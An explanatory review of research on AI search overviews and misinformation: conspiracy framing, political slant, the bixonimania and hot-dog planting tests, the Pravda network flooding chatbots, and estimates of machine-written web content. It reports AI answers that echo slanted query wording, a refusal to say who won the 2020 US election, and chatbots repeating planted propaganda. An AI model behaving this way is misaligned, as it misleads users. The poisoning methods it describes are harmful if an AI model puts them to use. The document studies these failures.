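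Most overviews for loaded searches rejected the conspiracy theory, but often they just called it misinformation without explaining why it was false. Chemtrail overviews rarely mentioned the theory. But 12.5% of overviews about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For example, the overview for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". This treats a baseless fear as a reasonable concern, even though it is hard to point to a false statement in the passage.

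The difference between the topics probably reflects their age. Researchers criticised Google's chemtrail results in 2015, and the company demoted the problematic pages. Others have also had more time to publish rebuttals that an overview can draw on. If this is right, conspiracy theories will be most persuasive in overviews when they are new.

The researchers chose searches to see how Google would respond to conspiratorial language, which most people who look up 15-minute cities probably don't use, so the 12.5% doesn't measure how often the public sees such overviews. The ordinary results for the same searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories.

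Google's response helps explain the effect. A spokesperson said that overviews, like traditional search, aim "to match content from the web to the words in your query". That is reasonable for a list of links, where someone who types a loaded phrase can see which sources use it, but an overview makes the matched content part of Google's own answer. This also happens outside politics. Aral and colleagues mention a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" that returned a list including better mood and concentration. The overview answered the question as asked, but someone deciding whether to start vaping would need to know about addiction.

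In the experiment on one-sided summaries, the researchers assigned the slant at random. In real searches, the slant may often follow the searcher's wording, so overviews could strengthen existing suspicions more often than they create new ones.

### Political slant

The evidence on partisan slant is mostly about which sources overviews cite. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than ordinary search results did. But citations are an unreliable guide to an overview's content, because it can take a neutral fact from a partisan newspaper or a partisan argument from a neutral one.

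The largest study of a single vote has the same limit. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how the research group AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich followed a Swiss referendum on capping the population at 10 million. From April until the vote on 14 June 2026, their software ran 456 searches twice a day from Zurich and Bern, in five languages, on Google and Bing. It collected 47,728 AI summaries with about 940,000 citations. More than half of the citations were to 78 web pages, so a few publishers supplied much of what voters read in the summaries.

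The researchers read the most-cited pages and labelled each as for the proposal, against it or balanced. According to Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*, about a third were balanced, and more of the rest opposed the proposal than supported it. Voters later rejected it by 55% to 45%. AlgorithmWatch CH stresses that the labels don't show which way the summaries themselves leaned. Critics of the proposal may have published more. The summaries usually listed arguments on both sides, though sometimes at unequal length.

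AlgorithmWatch also ran searches before three German state elections in September 2026. Reuter (2026), in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, reports that the main finding was how hard it is to understand when Google shows AI answers and which ones it shows. A news briefing by Renascence adds, without giving rates, that the overviews often relied on a narrow set of sources and sometimes leaned towards a particular political framing.

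Any slant in overviews should also be compared with the slant in ordinary search results, which aren't neutral. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report on searches that named no party, run before the 2024 European and US elections. In Europe, the results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past elections or news coverage would predict. In US searches about election issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% excluding the economy. These counts don't show that the results favoured far-right parties, because many mentions of such parties are critical. But an overview that drew evenly on these results would have the same emphasis.

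Summarising can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares news articles with the summaries that AI tools in web browsers made of them. The summaries were less ideological than the articles and less favourable or hostile to either US party. Unlike search summaries, which combine several pages, each of these condensed a single article. The tools also toned down articles favourable to Republicans much more than other articles. Each summary could therefore be more neutral than its source while the summaries as a whole were less favourable to Republicans than the articles.

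Google can avoid a slanted answer by giving none, but that can mislead too. In October 2026, its conversational AI Mode declined to tell users in the US who had won the 2020 presidential election, although it told people in other countries that Joe Biden had. *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that Google called this a technical gap. A test that counted only false statements would have recorded no error, but someone who already doubted the result could easily have taken the refusal to mean that it was still in dispute.

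## How does one error reach many people?

Suppose a humour website publishes a joke that adults should take ibuprofen with every meal. Google's software retrieves the page, and its AI overview repeats the advice without any sign that it was a joke. Some readers believe it, and one of them recommends it on a fitness blog. The next search for pages about daily ibuprofen then retrieves two pages with the same advice.

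Reporters and researchers have repeatedly documented the early steps of this cycle, often by planting falsehoods themselves. The evidence for the later steps consists of a handful of cases and a simulation. Nobody has followed an ordinary error through the whole cycle or counted how many people it misled.

### From a false page to an answer

When Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, one of them recommended eating rocks for their health benefits. Fortune (2024) reported that it had apparently drawn on an article in the Onion, a satirical newspaper. Someone who opens the Onion can tell from its name and other headlines not to take the advice seriously, but the overview repeated the advice without those cues.

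Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, later showed how quickly this can happen. He published an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, in which he put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest he had made up. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact within 24 hours.

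Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar with an invented disease. In early 2024, she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no other scientist has reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly linked to screens. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

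Some of those answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which few people would do. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she only described symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. So the false page got into the answers, but most people with sore eyes would probably have stopped reading before bixonimania came up.

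### From an answer back to a source

For the cycle to continue, someone has to publish what the AI wrote. The bixonimania case doesn't show this happening, though it is often told as if it did. A peer-reviewed journal article cited the fake preprints and described the condition as emerging, but the scientists who cited them may have found them through an ordinary search rather than an AI answer. Osmanovic Thunström says language models then treated the condition as more credible. The error therefore spread from fake preprints to a real paper, and perhaps from there to AI systems.

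Germain's hot dog claim comes closer to a full cycle. After the AI systems repeated it, he wrote a BBC article explaining that it was false. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title from him with an article about a later contest in Paris, and failed. Germain guesses that his claim was harder to displace because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. He is basing this on one failed attempt.

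Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the cycle in *RAG Collapse*. They work at Graphite Growth, a company that tracks how AI systems answer marketers' questions. They had a language model write ten answers to a question, using a set of real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's overviews had cited. The model then expanded one of its answers into an online article, which replaced one of the original pages, and the process repeated. In other versions, they replaced all the pages at once, or added the new articles to a pool and let a search tool choose among them.

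Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in "collapse", where the model gives essentially the same answer every time. When the model was asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, the first ten answers all differed. After five rounds, every answer named the same people, including one streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers. Another who had appeared often was gone. Repeated runs of the same question ended with different names, so chance partly determined who stayed.

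Chance could do the same for a false claim. Suppose the claim appears in one in ten answers, and someone turns a randomly chosen answer into an article. The article has a 90% chance of leaving the claim out, but if it includes the claim, the next ten answers will draw on a page that supports it. Druck and Smith also found that models cited articles they had written more often than the original pages, even after allowing for quality, so one such article can have a disproportionate influence.

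The simulation doesn't show that this happens to facts on the real web. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, and measured whether the answers became alike, not whether they became false. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own articles, whereas a real article has to compete with everything else online. The only new articles during the simulation came from the model. For a question like the one about ibuprofen, hospitals and health services would keep publishing pages that contradict the error.

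### Machine-written sources

For the cycle to matter outside a simulation, search summaries must draw on AI-written pages, and they do. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, studied Google's overviews on topics such as health and money. The overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages ranked equally well in the search results. Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't among the retrieved results. Those pages may have come from Google's related searches.

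In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written, flagged about 16% of the pages the chatbots cited. The share was highest for questions about the environment. People choose to consult these chatbots, so the 16% isn't an estimate for search summaries.

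*AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports a much larger figure. Ahrefs, the search-marketing company that published it, found that 87.8% of the pages cited in overviews were at least "AI-assisted", a much broader category that can include an article a person wrote and then tidied up with AI. Ahrefs also found almost no correlation (0.017) between how much of a page was AI-written and its position among the citations, and concluded that Google neither rewards nor penalises AI writing. But the correlation covers only pages Google had already chosen to cite, so it can't show whether AI writing affects that choice.

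Two machine-written pages can look like independent sources when both repeat the same model's mistake. Machine-written pages can also be accurate; a hospital, for example, could use AI to draft good advice. None of these studies measured how many of the cited pages had copied an error from an earlier AI answer.

### Topics with few good pages

When Germain invented his hot-dog contest, his page was the only one about it. He would have had a harder time convincing Google that Plato was a hot-dog champion, because many pages describe who Plato was. Similarly, every early page about bixonimania came from the team that invented it, so the software had nothing to compare those pages with.

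Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Topics like this are called data voids, and Google says it tries to limit AI overviews on them. News creates temporary voids, because a false story can appear before anyone has had time to check it.

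Errors get into overviews most easily on obscure topics, but few people search for those topics. Such an error reaches many people only if the topic suddenly becomes popular or people share the answer elsewhere. Still, the few who search may have a lot at stake.

In August 2026, federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love and Taylor Chan with wire fraud and conspiracy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (*Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). They allege that Love pretended to play for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, while Chan posed as his financial adviser. According to the FBI, the pair took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, many of whom they met through dating apps.

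Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document stating that search engines and AI "occasionally" identified Love as a real 49ers player because of his own social media posts. Love then showed one of these answers to his followers on Instagram. He told them, "That's not me, that's Google," in a video that the Los Angeles Times reviewed and REVOLT describes.

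Love's own posts now looked like confirmation from someone else. The women had followed the usual advice to check a claim against another source, but that source depended on the same claim. No court has tested these allegations, and the reports don't establish how many of the women saw an AI overview or whether one changed anyone's decision. A convincing fraudster might have succeeded without one.

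### Planted content

Some people try to influence Google's overviews on purpose, though Love may not have. People were manipulating search results before AI summaries existed. In the 2000s, pranksters made Tony Blair's web page appear when people searched for "liar", until Google changed its software in 2007. Searchers could tell that this was a joke, but an overview can present a planted claim as fact under Google's name.

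Much of the content planted online today is commercial. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's own list, with that company ranked first, about 44% of the time in searches for the best product of some kind. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online.

Governments and their allies also try to get chatbots to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreads falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An article in Lawfare argues that what AI systems absorb and repeat has turned out to be a greater threat than the fake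 material people make with them.

Publishing the same falsehood in several places can make it look well supported. A false story claimed that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach the president. When NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people had signed, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and Copilot cited AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. Someone who consulted both chatbots would have seen the same story from two different outlets.

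AI answers about elections may be particularly open to influence from people with a stake in the result. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) analysed the sources that four AI models with web access cited during Japan's 2026 election. Depending on the model, 24.8% to 44.3% of citations were to self-published pages such as party websites, and only 1.4% to 3.0% were to independent institutions such as government agencies. These figures don't measure manipulation, since a party's website is the right source for what the party promises. But they show that parties can write a good deal of the material used to answer voters' questions.

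### A test with state propaganda

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July to see how often planted content succeeds. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

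The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. AI search summaries did so less often, but still more than half of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR then compared how often each kind of tool left a falsehood completely unchallenged. Chatbots did so less often than ordinary search results, and search summaries did so more often. So people who chose to ask an AI got better answers, on average, than people shown an AI summary they hadn't asked for.

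The comparison favored ordinary search. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass. Most searchers open one page or none, and many would have missed the accurate one. This lenient standard strengthens the evidence that chatbots did better than search and weakens the evidence that summaries did worse.

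The summaries also differed a lot by company. Google's overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the falsehood. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the falsehood. DuckDuckGo's were between the two on both measures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, Google's overview and all six chatbots corrected the premise.

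With only 15 stories, one story changes a tool's score by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Google called the questions "rare" and objected that many of the supposed failures offered useful context and links. Rare questions on new topics are a reasonable way to test whether planted content works, because that is where it has the best chance. Their rarity is a fair objection if the aim is to estimate how much propaganda the public sees.

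NPR's results also don't show why chatbots did better. Chatbots sometimes examined where a claim came from. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the petition figures seemed to originate with Chinese state media. Longer answers leave more room for such caveats but can also make them easier to miss. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta's chatbot repeated it and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

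### What happens after a correction

Companies can change an individual answer quickly once a journalist points it out. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Gizmodo reports that after Germain's BBC article, the answer in Google's overview was that there were no prominent technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. When prodded, it also mentioned a misinformation case but did not link to Germain's website or his BBC article.

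But a fix for one question may not extend to others. Germain had also published an article about traffic police who were hula-hooping champions. When a Scientific American journalist interviewed him after the hot-dog story came out, she searched for these officers and got an overview describing a fictional sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

An error can also survive in copies. Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, according to The Decoder. The preprint server took down both bixonimania papers, but that doesn't undo their effect on a language model already trained on them. A summary based on current web pages may therefore drop an error sooner than a chatbot answering from its training, provided the pages have changed.

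Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. But if Germain is right about the hot dog case, an article that repeats a claim to deny it can also make the claim look better established.

All of these corrections came after journalists or researchers drew attention to the errors. An error that nobody reports might last much longer, but no study described here has measured how long a summary takes to change after its source changes.

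### Errors that do not spread

Google's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's AI features use the same protections that block "the overwhelming majority of spam" from search results. Germain managed to plant a claim despite these protections, but Notopoulos tried and failed.

Better ranking software might close some of these gaps. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), researchers at the South Korean search company Naver mixed deliberately harmful pages into a collection. A standard keyword-matching method let through about 19% of the harmful content, and ranking methods based on language models suppressed it better. The researchers also warn that well-written AI pages could crowd out other sources. Software that looks for harmful pages might not stop this, because the pages would seem acceptable.

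Some errors also appear only some of the time. Popular Science's *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour* points out that an overview that is wrong the first time may be right when someone repeats the search. If a false claim appears in one run out of five, about four fifths of the people who search won't see it, whereas an error in a printed encyclopaedia is in every copy.

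The pages that AI models cite also change from day to day. Zhang and Xiao tracked every page the models cited on an election issue over seven days. The share cited on all seven days was 8.8% for social insurance, a long-standing issue, and 2.7% for amending the constitution, which was more tied to events. A single false page would therefore usually have influenced the answers for only part of the week. It could do more damage on a long-standing issue, where pages stay in use longer, but those issues also tend to have more good pages that contradict it.

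### From person to person

The last route is conversation. Someone might read in an AI overview that daily ibuprofen is fine and repeat it to her family over dinner. They hear the claim without seeing the overview, its links or Google's warning that AI makes mistakes.

How much this adds depends on how many other people each believer convinces. Suppose an overview misleads N people, each of them convinces r others on average, and each of those convinces r more. If r is below 1, the total is

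N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r)

Conversation adds only 11% to the total if one believer in ten convinces one other person (r = 0.1), but doubles it if one in two does (r = 0.5). None of the studies described here measured r for AI answers, or how often people repeat an AI answer without saying it came from AI.

The closest evidence comes from Melumad and Yun, who found that readers were less willing to follow advice based on AI summaries, so some of a summary's influence may be lost when people pass it on. But those readers were judging advice from strangers, and people may be less critical of advice from a sister.

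People sometimes name the source of an answer they repeat. Love said his came from Google because that made his story more believable. A screenshot of an overview can make the answer seem authoritative to people who never made the search, and the screenshot stays in circulation after Google has corrected it.

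## How much of the web is machine-written, and does it sway readers?

Someone who skips the AI Overview and opens an article about ibuprofen might never learn that a language model wrote it. Recent estimates of how much text is machine-written range from 10% of English-language pages to half of new English-language articles. In experiments, machine-written text changes opinions almost as much as human writing does. But much of the machine-written text on the web is on pages that probably have few visitors.

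### How detectors estimate a share

Researchers rely on AI detectors because they can't ask the people behind millions of web pages how they wrote them. Some detectors, such as those from the company Pangram, are trained on many labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI writing tends to use the words another model would predict.

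Both kinds of detector make mistakes. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) built a tool on Binoculars, and it labelled a website hosting the Bible as machine-written. The Bible appears so often in training data that its wording is very predictable to language models.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written pages that it correctly flags. The flagged share mixes the two:

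flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of pages, with a 2% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate. Then

true share = (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 11.4%

The correction is small here because the detector's errors nearly cancel. In every 1,000 pages, it misses about 11 machine-written ones and wrongly flags about 18 human-written ones.

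The same detector does much worse when machine-written pages are rare. If the true share is 1%, then in every 1,000 pages it will flag 9 of the 10 machine-written ones and about 20 of the 990 human-written ones. The flagged share will be 2.9%, almost three times the true share, and more than two thirds of the flagged pages will be human-written. The corrected figure also becomes very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. Someone who believed the rate was 3% instead of 2% would conclude that there was no machine-written text.

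Error rates from laboratory tests may not hold on real web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Pangram's free detector to flag 1% of the human-written text in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022 and counted every flag as a false positive, because almost nobody was publishing AI text then. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

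The detection rate is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of which pages on today's web are machine-written. Researchers generate their own examples instead, and these go out of date. He and colleagues' tool caught almost all the sites they made in 2025 with Wix's AI website builder. In September 2026, after Wix overhauled the builder, the researchers made 67 more sites, and the tool caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it on the whole web sample would have cost more than 300 times as much. Estimates from free detectors may therefore be too low, and the problem will get worse as people switch to newer models.

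### Written or edited

A language model might write a whole article from a one-line prompt, or only fix the grammar in an article a person wrote. A person might also rewrite a model's draft. Detectors don't reliably distinguish these cases because a model leaves similar wording patterns in text it writes and text it edits.

Detectors also differ in how they classify text that people and language models produce together. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, which had typically produced about three quarters of the text. Pangram's free detector flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. He and colleagues had language models polish the text of 328 human-written sites, and their tool labelled at most three of these as mainly machine-written. This suited their search for sites with little human input,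 but a study using Pangram would probably have counted many of the same pages as AI text.

It matters to readers whether a model wrote an article or only edited it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to tidy up her article on ibuprofen has presumably checked the advice, whereas nobody may have checked an article that a model wrote from a prompt. An estimate that combines the two is a poor measure of how much of the web has no human author.

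### Estimates for web pages

Visokay and colleagues ran the largest study, sampling 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies the public web. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 29.5% for .com addresses, and about 6% for .gov or .edu addresses.

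In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues used the same archive and free Pangram detector. They found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026.

They didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so closes little of the gap. Pew Research Center puts the false-positive rate at around 1%. If the detection rate was 72.5%, as Visokay and colleagues found for English text written entirely by AI, then

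true share = (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01) ≈ 12.6%

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which pages each team counted and how readily it flagged them. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which excluded about two in five of the archive's pages. They also found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. The detector flagged more old pages in their study than in the Pew study, which suggests they set it to flag more readily. A stricter setting misses more AI text, so 72.5% may be too high a detection rate for the Pew study. Visokay and colleagues' margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, doesn't cover choices like these.

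Estimates for new pages are higher, because archives still hold many pages from before ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language sites from the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of those published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing company Graphite studied 55,400 English-language articles and found that the share written mainly by AI reached about half in early 2025 and then stayed there.

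Visokay and colleagues found that AI text has been spreading faster since January 2025, at 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. If half of new articles are machine-written and most old ones aren't, each month's articles will raise the overall share, even with the plateau Graphite found among new articles. This doesn't explain why the rise sped up. Perhaps publishers are also adding AI text to existing pages, or AI editing is still spreading while fully machine-written articles have levelled off.

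### Newspapers, Wikipedia and reviews

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram's paid detector labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but an independent test put the detector's false-positive rate at 0.08%, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the results.

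An average across articles gives a small-town paper's story the same weight as one with a national audience. The share of articles with signs of AI was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, so the average newspaper reader probably meets less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Rates also varied by subject and were highest in weather reports. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guest writers. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

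For Wikipedia, the best available estimate is older. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that detectors flagged just over 5% of newly created English articles. They had set the detectors to a 1% false-positive rate, so even with perfect detection the true share would have been nearer 4%:

(0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 4.0%

New articles are a tiny part of Wikipedia, and they aren't the ones that most people read.

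Reviews are harder to measure because many are shorter than the 50 words Pangram's free detector needs, and a page that lists many reviews gets a single score for all of them. Visokay and colleagues therefore make no estimate for individual reviews, comments or social media posts. For sites where users write the content, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis that put the AI-generated share at roughly 40% on Medium and Quora, but only 2.5% on Reddit.

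| Study | When | What was sampled | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | Archived pages in all languages | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | Archived English pages | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Mid-2025 | New English websites | 35% |
| Graphite | Early 2026 | New English articles | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | Summer 2025 | New US newspaper articles | 9.1% |
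| Brooks and colleagues | 2024 | New English Wikipedia articles | Over 5% |
| He and colleagues | 2025 | Sites in Bing's how-to results | 13.6% |

### Whether anyone reads these pages

All but the last row of the table measure what people publish, not what they read. Even if every figure is correct, most of this text could have almost no audience.

He and colleagues found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author. The owner can profit from a huge number of pages even if each gets only occasional visits, so the number of posts is a very poor guide to how many people read them.

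Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text is most common on obscure sites. They grouped sites by PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would land on each site. The AI share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses. Nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the two least connected of the six groups. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that 16% to 21% of the pages a random link-follower landed on would contain AI text, compared with 24% of all pages. However, people don't browse at random, and the archive leaves out most social media.

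Search results are a better guide to what people are likely to see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* estimates that 14% of articles ranking in Google are AI-generated, far below the AI-generated share of new articles. Graphite infers that AI content performs badly in search. But many high-ranking articles predate ChatGPT, which would lower the AI share even if Google treated AI and human writing equally. Search Engine Land describes a 16-month test in which unedited AI articles on new websites lost their rankings within months, though new sites often struggle to rank whoever writes them.

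Other results suggest that machine-written pages do reach searchers. He et al. ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 43.8% of them returned at least one mainly machine-written site in the first ten results. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. In Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, pages that were at least half AI content held almost 18% of the top three positions in Google in June 2026. On social media, AI writing is linked to more engagement, according to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026).

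The sceptic's view probably holds for most machine-written pages, but not for all of them. People who search for practical advice will often find a few machine-written pages in the results, and may also read those pages' claims in an AI overview that cites them.

### Whether readers can tell

Most people are bad at recognising AI text, even when they are looking for it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants judged whether a person or a language model had written online profiles, such as those on dating sites, and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They tended to treat first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but language models produce both.

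Frequent chatbot use seems to make people much better at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked five people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, 2025). People who never use chatbots are therefore probably among the least likely to notice that an article is machine-written. But the group was small, and its members knew that some of the articles came from AI, whereas someone reading about knee pain has no particular reason to wonder who wrote the page.

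The kind of text may also matter. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (2026) reviews earlier research on automated news and concludes that readers can barely tell routine automated reports from those written by journalists. Readers found human writing more engaging, however, and trusted automated text less when its style wasn't objective. Much of this research predates ChatGPT, so the gap may have narrowed since.

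### Persuasion with and without a label

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared machine-written articles with human ones in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write articles making the same arguments. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Agreement was 24.4% among people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version.

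GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19 points and the originals by 23, so GPT-3's had about four fifths of the effect. When a person edited the instructions to GPT-3 or discarded its weaker articles, the gap narrowed or disappeared. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3 and could probably at least match the originals. But the experiment measured agreement straight after reading, on claims that many participants had probably never considered. The eight-week field experiment on stealth AI persuasion found little change in political opinions, so repeated exposure may not have a lasting effect on firmer views.

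In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. The labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, so the result isn't due to people ignoring the labels.

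In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, participants rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when the headlines were labelled as AI-generated (Altay and Gilardi, 2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*). This held whether or not the headline was true and whether or not AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute it to people assuming that the labelled headlines were written entirely by AI.

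The difference may arise because a headline gives no reasons, so readers have little to judge it by except its source. The policy messages contained arguments, which people could find convincing whoever wrote them. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have reassured them. If the first explanation is right, a label on a machine-written article about ibuprofen might make people less likely to open it but do little to protect those who read it.

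What people say about AI labels is a poor guide to whether AI text sways them. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it, but as with search summaries, lower trust need not mean less persuasion.

### A field case from an investor site

Investors publish analyses of companies on Seeking Alpha, a website with roughly 20 million active users. After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles that detectors flagged as AI-assisted rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5%. In 2023 the site began treating AI use as plagiarism and enforced a ban, and the share fell steeply. Bradshaw, Ma and colleagues used this rise and fall to study about 76,000 articles, as described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*.

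The correction for detector errors changes the peak only slightly. If the initial 1.6% consisted entirely of false positives and the detectors caught every AI-assisted article, the true peak was

(0.135 − 0.016) / (1 − 0.016) ≈ 12.1%

Readers left fewer comments on the AI-assisted articles, and editors were less likely to feature them. Share trading volume rose by 15.6% from the ten minutes before publication to the ten minutes after for human-written articles, and by 8.0% for AI-assisted ones. The trading data are stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because readers were risking their own money and the comparison didn't depend on telling them which articles involved AI.

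The smaller market reaction to AI-assisted articles may not be due to the AI wording, since people who turned to AI may have had less to say in the first place. AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months' experience on the site moved the market significantly more than those by people who had joined just after ChatGPT's release, so the author's knowledge seems to matter. A smaller reaction also doesn't mean that readers were less misled, because trading volume doesn't measure whether an article was right.

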